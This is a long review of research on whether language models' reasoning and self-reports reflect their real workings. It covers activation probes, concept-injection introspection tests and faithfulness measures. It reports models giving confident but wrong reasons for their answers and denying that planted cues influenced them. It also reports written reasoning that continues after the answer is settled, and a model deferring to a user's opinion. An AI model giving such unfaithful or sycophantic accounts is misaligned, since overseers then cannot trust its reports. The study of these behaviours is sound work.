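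Most studies score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A probe's high score shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose longer questions tend to be harder, and the activations reflect a question's length. A probe could then forecast errors from length even if length has no effect on the answer. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) did this for a probe that reads a problem's difficulty. The change moved the probe's reading, but at the strength tested it didn't alter how long the model reasoned.

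### Will the attempt succeed?

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. They used two small models and three collections of mathematics problems, with 10,000 problems for training and 1,000 for testing in each case. Half of the attempts succeeded, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same forecast from the text. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, before the model had written any tokens.

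| Problems | Llama 3.1 8B, activations | Llama 3.1 8B, text | Mistral 7B, activations | Mistral 7B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 60.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| Olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Chinese school exams | 69.1 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |

Probes on the activations predicted better than BERT every time, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 points. Using only the words, BERT achieved on average about three-quarters of the probes' improvement over guessing. BERT is a weak baseline, and a current model that understood the mathematics might well do better. The probes' scores may also be slightly too high, because Afzal and colleagues seem to have used the test problems to choose the model's best layer.

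*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between probes and text-based forecasts for some models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a forecast from the question's words and 0.61 for one from its length. But forecasting got harder when the model reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B on its lowest reasoning setting, the probe scored 0.78 and the forecast from the question's words scored 0.68. On the highest setting, these fell to 0.64 and 0.58, while the model's own accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. A more flexible probe scored 0.76 on that setting, though it did much worse than the linear one on a related task. The scores may have fallen because more of the outcome depended on what the model worked out while reasoning, but the probe also had fewer failures to train on.

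These forecasts are useful even if nobody understands them. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send easy problems to cheap models and matched the best model's accuracy on one benchmark at about 70 percent lower cost.

As explanations they are thin, because a probe can score well just by telling hard problems from easy ones. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the easy problems and 30 percent of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Then 75 percent of its successes are on easy problems and 87.5 percent of its failures are on hard ones. A probe that detects only "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of

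0.75 × 0.875 + ½ (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) = 0.81

where the second term counts ties as half. That is as good as many published results, and the probe would have no information about the particular attempt.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) objects that most studies in this area do not control for problem difficulty. The objection applies, for example, to *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which concludes that the model "knows" from the start whether it will succeed. A probe on activations at the first step of reasoning reaches an AUROC of 0.787, which is 0.197 higher than a classifier that reads the text of that step. But those activations also reflect the question, so the probe may only be detecting that the problem is hard.

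Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question rules out this possibility. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes such a test using activations from early in the response. Across different questions, the activations added only about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that used token probabilities and features of the question. Between attempts at the same question, they scored 0.74, while the baseline was right 52 percent of the time. The test had only 73 pairs, and the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.83, but the result is still decent evidence that activations carry some information about how a particular attempt will go.

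Sometimes an easier method gives the same forecast. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted which physics questions would expose a model's sensitivity to shortcuts. It scored about 0.76, far above a classifier applied to the written reasoning (0.60) and a language model acting as judge (0.48). But a forecast based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, scored 0.73, and the test was too small to distinguish the two.

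### Answers, refusals and tool calls

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before answering, on 27 collections of classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. A probe applied at the end of the prompt predicted the answer that would follow the explanation. They used its prediction only when its confidence was above a threshold, set so that about 90 percent of its predictions on separate examples were right. Otherwise the model wrote its explanation as usual. This cut computation by 65 percent on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Many of these tasks need little reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the answer could often be predicted before the explanation.

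The same method can forecast whether a model will decline to answer. It made predictions for 15 percent of the questions in one collection, 44 percent in another, and 83 percent of a mixture of malicious and harmless requests. More than 90 percent of these predictions were right. It also predicted some failures to follow a required format. It did worse when the outputs were long, and it could not predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, which Ashok and May think requires knowledge the model lacks. This seems to conflict with the results on mathematics, but the difficulty of a problem may be detectable even when a false fact the model has learned is indistinguishable from a true one.

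For reasoning models, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared forecasts from activations with forecasts from the written reasoning. They gave models harmful requests and predicted from the reasoning whether the response would be a refusal. They scored the predictions by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted refusals that were refusals, and recall is the share of actual refusals that the method predicted. On one benchmark, a linear probe scored 69 for the model s1.1-7B, while GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text, scored 52. In a smaller test, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they had learned to rely on irrelevant features such as length.

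The probe's F1 was about 50 at the start of the reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports the same gradual improvement in forecasts of harmful responses, whereas forecasts of mathematical errors were nearly at their best after 5 percent of the reasoning. Whether a model will comply with a harmful request therefore seems partly undetermined when it starts to reason.

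Decisions to use a tool look more settled before reasoning begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The prompt makes this prediction easier because it lists the available tools, and anyone who sees that none fits the request can make a good guess.

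The researchers also calculated the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that did not, then added or subtracted this difference while the models ran. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions when the models reasoned first. Using an unrelated direction of similar size reversed none. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the change, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

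So the direction affects the decision, and the written reasoning can change to fit an influence that doesn't appear in it. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the difference while the model was writing, not just beforehand, so the experiment can't show that the model's state before the reasoning had already determined the decision.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

If a model has settled on an answer early, the rest of its written reasoning may contribute nothing to it. To look for this, researchers at Goodfire took responses from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and tried to predict the final choice from each point in the reasoning. They used three methods:

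- An *attention probe* combined the activations from all the tokens so far and learned which tokens to give the most weight.
- *Forced answering* was the early-stopping test from Lanham's experiments.
- A *text monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the answer it was heading towards, or replied that it couldn't tell.

The attention probe predicted R1's final answers to MMLU exam questions with 88 percent accuracy, averaged over all positions. A probe that read a single token was 32 percent accurate, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28 percent, which is about chance. So the activations contained the answer, though not at every token.

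The three methods' results differed greatly between easy and hard questions. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, whose science questions need several steps, all three began near chance and improved together for R1. The contrast was less clear for GPT-OSS, where the text monitor lagged somewhat even on the harder questions. Smaller versions of R1 also settled on their answers later on the same MMLU questions, which fits the necessity argument.

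In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish. One question was about the meaning of "New World Order." The probe's confidence in B was over 90 percent from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Goodfire calls such reasoning "performative", but the evidence does not fully support the term. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the question itself, but on an easy exam question, a reader could usually have predicted R1's answer by working out the right one. The monitor's delay therefore shows how late the answer becomes apparent in the text, but gives little indication of how early an outsider could have forecast it. The later reasoning also had some value, since stopping R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens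 but reduced accuracy to 97 percent of its original level.

Other passages seem to reflect a real change of mind. One question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared about 2 times per 100 steps in the R1 responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 times in the others. In R1's responses to MMLU questions, reconsiderations tended to appear soon after the probe's prediction shifted, but this pattern disappeared or reversed with other questions, with the other model, or with different analysis settings. A remark such as "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain during a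 response, but it does not reliably show when the model's answer changed.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Forecasters are most useful on new inputs, where results are mixed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes also worked on other collections of factual questions, where they predicted correctness better than the confidence that the models stated in words. But on school mathematics their AUROC was only about 0.6 to 0.7, as Lugoloobi and colleagues point out. *DRIFT* (2026) reports AUROCs mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 when a probe that reads only the question is trained on one factual collection and tested on another. Ashok and May's method lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points on collections it had not been trained on, though it had not lowered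 accuracy on those it had.

Larger changes in the data can make a probe perform worse than chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studies probes for a related task, detecting untruthful statements. They scored above 0.95 on data like their training data, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Chance is 0.5, so that probe tended to rank the statements the wrong way round.

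In such cases, the activations usually still contain information about correctness. According to *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), a new probe trained on the new data can still work well, because the change is in how the activations relate to correctness. This helps little when an operator wants warning of a rare kind of failure, since training a new probe requires examples of that failure.

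### Giving the reason in advance

A probe that predicts a model will choose B doesn't explain why, though what the probe detects sometimes offers a hint. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that its probes often picked up general concepts instead of answer labels. When the task was to spot anachronisms, for example, the probe's direction corresponded to words such as "impossible". That is closer to a reason than "yes" or "no", but it doesn't identify what in the sentence was impossible.

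A full reason for a choice may also include the alternatives the model considered. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for these as a model chose actions in small worlds with fixed rules. Sion used a probe to identify what would have followed an action the model did not choose. The probe succeeded on 2 percent of 293 pairs of worlds, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 percent. Sion cautions that one probe's failure doesn't show that the model didn't represent the alternatives.

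Anthropic's attribution graphs provide the best example of a reason found in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Claude then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "green". As Unpredictable Tokens' *how a llm thinks* summarises it, the model selects the last word first and then writes the line to fit.

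Besides forecasting how the line will end, the planned word helps explain why the earlier words in the line are there, and changing it changed those words too. A log of the finished couplet would show only that the lines rhyme, which would be equally true if the model had chosen the last word at the last moment.

The plan covered only one short line, and a project page on Manifund, a funding site, criticizes Anthropic for giving evidence from only one prompt. *What's the plan?* (2026) later reported planning circuits in open models that parallel those in Claude. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui trained probes on models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In all three families, the probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and they did better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced activations to see whether the rhyme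 would change, and found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on the information at the line break. In the other models, a probe could forecast the rhyme from activations that apparently had little effect on which rhyme the model wrote.

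## Experiments that ask a model about its own workings

The obvious way to learn why a model did something is to ask it, which requires no probe or access to its weights. Mehta's models apparently noticed cues but mostly denied being influenced by them, which is some reason to distrust the replies. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for decades.

### Wrong reasons from people

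*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When they asked directly whether position could have played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

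In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the rate of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students gave other reasons for their answers, for example that their mothers used Tide. When asked specifically about the words, about a third said they had probably had an effect, but these reports matched the actual influence poorly. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for one word the number of students who reported an effect was more than twice the number the researchers estimated it had influenced.

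Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read an extract from a novel about a drowned baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students who first read the extract without the description predicted almost the same effect. The readers' reports about themselves were therefore no better than an outsider's guess. The theory also explains why people are often right about their reasons, since the real cause is often plausible.

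Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student whose mother uses Tide may have been right that this mattered, even if the word pair mattered too. Comparing groups can't show which individuals gave a wrong reason.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent even counting those they mentioned later. Some people justified the choice with features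 that only the wrong face had. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons given for swapped and unswapped photographs equally detailed, emotional and confident. A few answers still described the face the person had originally chosen, so some trace of the real choice remained.

*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) later compared the words people used in swapped and unswapped trials and found very few differences. Hall (2010) reports the same effect with tastes and smells, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

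These results show that people can give a fluent, detailed and confident reason that is wrong without lying. Models have learned from a vast number of human explanations, so they have plenty of plausible theories to draw on. Claude seems to have drawn on one when it claimed to have carried the 1 while adding 36 and 59. But the results from people don't show that models can never report their own states correctly, or that models' errors have the same cause. Those questions need separate experiments. Researchers can change a model's internal state directly and see whether its report changes, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with shoppers.

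### What would count as introspection

A model's report about itself counts as introspection here if it meets three conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. An outsider must also be unable to work out the same thing from the model's behaviour alone.

Suppose a model correctly reports that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. The report meets the first condition, but it may not be introspective, because the model may have guessed or may have read that language models tend to be bad at this. To check the second condition, researchers could train the model until it multiplies well, without using any text that mentions the improvement, and ask again. If it still reports being bad at multiplication, the report did not depend on the ability. To check the third, they could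 ask a different model the same question about the first one. If the second model gives the same answer, the first needed no inside knowledge to give it.

Explanations of single decisions have the same problem. A model's explanation that it rejected an applicant for lack of management experience may be correct only because anyone who read the application would have guessed the same reason.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds the condition that the model must register a fact about its state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may start a conventional sentence and end it with "love". The answer is accurate and depends on the state, but the model needn't have registered that state before answering. Lindsey admits that his experiments give only indirect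 evidence on this condition.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested the third condition by comparing models. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict, without written reasoning, a property of its own answer, such as the second letter or whether the number would be even. Before training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer.

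They then trained Llama 3.1 70B on its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage doesn't just go to the stronger model. Training on more examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

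In a second experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on Claude's answers, without asking it anything about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent. The predictions changed along with the model, which is evidence for the second condition.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would write and then reports the property it was asked about. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and then give "u". This would explain why models failed on questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a model can't write the story in a single forward pass.

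If that is the mechanism, the model can predict what it would answer but not necessarily why. Binder and colleagues also point out that anyone who wants the answer can run the model. In the test most relevant to explanation, models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence their answer. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5 percent of the time, so Llama had no advantage on the question that cue experiments test.

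Researchers also disagree about what the advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, which could make each better at predicting itself without introspection. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a newer benchmark to report that frontier models do have privileged access to how they would behave, although success on one task doesn't easily carry over to others.

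### Putting a concept into the activations

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models notice a change in their own activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. *Find the concept.* Record the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector for "bread".
2. *Explain the experiment.* Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network on some trials.
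3. *Inject.* Add the vector to the activations in one layer while the model reads the question and replies.
4. *Ask.* Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

In symbols, the injection changes an activation h to

h′ = h + α·v

where v is the vector for the concept and α is the strength. The prompt is the same whether or not there is an injection, so an outsider who sees only the prompt can't tell which trial is which.

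A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before using the injected word, named the right concept and stayed coherent. The first requirement excludes cases where the model could infer the injection from its own output, such as repeated mentions of bread. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though some internal versions trained to avoid refusals gave many. To check whether the injections made yes answers more likely in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the rate of yes answers didn't rise.

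The model still usually failed. With "ocean" injected, it once denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, it talked about the concept without noticing anything odd. Explaining the experiment in the prompt also helped a lot. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it recognised the concept.

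Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it after the forced answer had no such effect. So the model's claim about its intention depended on its earlier state, as the second condition requires. But the model made up a reason why the word had come to mind, when the real reason was the injection. A reader could not tell from the two statements that only the first had a basis in the activations.

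### What the model notices

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect of the injection experiment in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds it in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, with no false alarms under several versions of the prompt. In Gemma, it traces the effect to features that respond to the injection and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". The base model lacks this circuit and reports an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there is one. In OLMo, an open model from a different developer, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one first appears when training teaches the model to prefer one answer to another. Removing the activations behind refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent, so the usual tests may underestimate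 what models can detect.

A model can detect a change in its own workings without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its usable replies, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". If the model could partly detect the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept, but they were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words.

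Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal that something is unusual comes with an invented explanation of what it is. The comparison seems fair, but their controls also show that the signal is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report that another model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29 percent of the time. It reported injected thoughts at a higher rate, so there is an effect beyond a tendency to say yes, though not a very clear one.

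Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the signal is about the model's internal state at all. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. This alone is weak evidence against introspection, because the only other option, reporting nothing unusual, was also wrong. A better test added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance, and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation of either kind. The models seem able to detect that something is odd but unable to tell whether it came from the text or from their activations.

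Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection, in which a model learned to predict labels calculated from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well or better. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label. As in the multiplication example, the model gave right answers about itself using information that any outsider had.

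Even a report that does require internal information may need very little of it. In a test by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences and had to say which one the researchers had altered in its activations. A simple probe could find the sentence 98.3 percent of the time early in pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance, or 11.1 percent. By the end of its base training, the model reached 89.6 percent. But the probe reached 37 percent on a network with random weights that had learned nothing. The alteration leaves a trace that spreads through the network because of how the network is built, and a model can succeed by learning to read that one trace. (The score also depends heavily on the setting. When the researchers injected the vector six layers later, the finished model got only 37.7 percent.)

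This makes the injection experiments a weak basis for trusting models' explanations, though it doesn't prove that models can't introspect, and Rubin and colleagues don't take it as proof. In all of these experiments, the model reports a disturbance that the experimenters planted, and it is fairly bad at identifying it. To explain why it rejected an applicant, a model would have to report which of many ordinary activations had affected the decision.

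### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't naturally report such things, training might teach them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, along with other models, to answer three kinds of question about the original Llama model. The first kind is about what text activates a given feature. The second is about how replacing an activation with the one from a different prompt would affect the output, for example swapping in Rome's activation when the model is completing "Paris is the capital of". The third is about whether removing part of the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B, would change the model's answer.

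The correct answer to each question came from an existing method, either an automatic labelling tool or an experiment on the model. The third kind of question is the most useful for explanation because it is about influence.

The table gives their results for the first kind. The middle column shows how closely the descriptions of new features matched the existing labels, as judged by a language model. The last column shows results from a harder test on ordinary activations, which measures how well a description predicts where in a text the same pattern will be strong. Both scores are out of 100.

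| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains itself better than other models explain it, even larger ones, and they report the same pattern for the other two kinds of question. The training works, and the result for Qwen is striking. But the slightly older Llama 3 8B does as well as the model itself, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Some of the larger Llama's disadvantage also came from its vectors having a different length, which meant it needed a converter. Training the converter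 beforehand raised the larger model's score on ordinary activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

The explainer learns to imitate the tools that supplied its training answers. For someone who just wants good explanations, this matters more than whether they count as introspection. If a tool labels a feature "city names" when the feature responds to capital letters, the explainer will learn the mistake. Training answers about the effect of removing part of the prompt don't have this problem, because researchers got them by removing that part and running the model again.

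### Consistency as a training goal

Several of the same researchers have since proposed a more general goal. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should reward models when related answers are consistent with each other, as well as scoring each answer separately. One of those answers can be a model's description of its own behaviour, which then has to match what the model does.

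In the simplest version, a consistency function φ is 0 if a description fits the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. Training then tries to maximise

L(θ) + λ·E[φ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the usual training score, E[φ] is the average of φ over many tests, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Suppose a model writes that the professor's opinion didn't affect its answer. The trainer removes the opinion and asks again. If the answer reliably changes, φ is −1. If 7 of 10 such claims survive their tests, the average is −0.3.

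The same method can apply to statements made in advance. A model might estimate, before answering, that it has a 70 percent chance of getting a question right. The trainer collects 20 answers and checks whether about 14 are correct. An operator could use this forecast, although it requires an answer key and gives no reason why the model would fail.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy such a rule in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they keep the usual score in the formula. Training can also close the gap between a model's description and its behaviour by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to match it. Changing the behaviour is useful, as they note, for making models behave as they claim, but someone investigating a past decision needs the description to change, because the decision has already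 been made.

A big advantage of consistency tests is that outsiders can run them. They only need to edit a prompt and run the model several times, which is possible with most commercial models. A failed test is also strong evidence, because if removing a factor reliably changes the model's answer, a claim in its output that the factor didn't matter is wrong.

Passing is weaker evidence. Suppose a model rejects applicants only if they are both over 50 and have less than ten years of management experience. It rejects a 55-year-old with six years and gives her lack of experience as the reason. A tester changes the six years to twelve, and the model accepts her. The explanation has passed, but the model would also have accepted a 30-year-old with six years of experience, so her age was just as decisive. The tester would find this out only by changing her age instead, and nothing in the explanation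 suggests doing that.

More tests can catch omissions like this one, but some false explanations fit all the behaviour that anyone is likely to test. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits every sum that Claude gets right. Training for consistency rewards any description that predicts the model's answers, whether or not it is faithful. That includes a description the model has memorized about itself, as it might memorize a fact about someone else.

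## Tests of what a reader learns from the written reasoning

Some researchers measure how much an explanation helps a reader predict what a model did or will do. They compare the scores of predictions made with and without the explanation.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the reader sees a question and an explanation and predicts the model's answer. This can be too easy, because an explanation often reveals the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the question, the answer and the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a changed question. An explanation has *counterfactual simulatability* if it helps the reader make that second prediction correctly.

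Suppose a model reads about a 45-year-old man with chest pain and decides that he doesn't have heart disease. A reader sees the model's explanation and has to predict its answer for a 65-year-old man with the same symptoms and ECG. If the explanation is that the ECG is normal, the reader will expect the same answer. If the explanation is that the man is too young, the reader will expect a different one. A researcher then gives the model the second description. If it now diagnoses heart disease, only the explanation about age would have led the reader to predict that.

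Readers can often guess the second answer without an explanation, so the score has to allow for that. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A reader who gets 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 79 with them achieves 30 percent of the possible improvement (0.09/0.30).

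Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of two-answer questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Each pair had an original question and a changed one. Most of the changed questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other models, none of them state of the art, acted as readers. The tested models' explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. The conclusion was the same when the readers got the written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users.

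Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

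Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations contain information about its reasons that other models' explanations lack. They replaced the model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain, in percent.

| Family of the model that answered | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
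| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, because in every family a model's own explanations worked better than those from other models. The advantage is small. Gemini has no access to what GPT-5 computed when it explains an answer that both models gave, yet such explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from ideas that many models share about what matters in a diagnosis or a salary, so an explanation can pass this test without describing how the particular model reached its answer.

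The benefit also depends on the questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test in which both people and models made the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. But when Karvonen and colleagues used the ordinary conversations from their prompt-editing experiments, the explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five reader models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After they trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weak readers but made the strong readers' predictions worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

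Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the different tasks may explain the disagreement. This seems likely, because a patient record has perhaps a dozen features, so an explanation that names two of them covers many of the changes a researcher could make. In an open conversation, almost anything could matter, such as the names of two parameters in a piece of code, so a model is much less likely to mention the detail that does.

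### Training reasoning to support predictions

Hase and Potts turned the test into a training method. Its main version uses planted cues, and each round has four steps:

1. Give the model a two-option question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and record its reasoning and answer. Record its answer without the cue too.
2. Show another model the question, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
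3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to describe the cue's influence correctly, with up to ten attempts.
4. Train the model to produce the texts that led to right predictions and to avoid the others.

The method does not penalize a model for following a cue. In one test question, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her and gave reasons of its own. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her again, so a reader could now see that it was deferring to her.

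The researchers scored the reader by the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean = √(TPR × TNR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cue-driven answers that the reader identifies, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other answers that the reader correctly clears. A reader who identifies 80 percent of the first group and clears 90 percent of the second scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. A reader who suspects every answer scores zero, because their TNR is zero.

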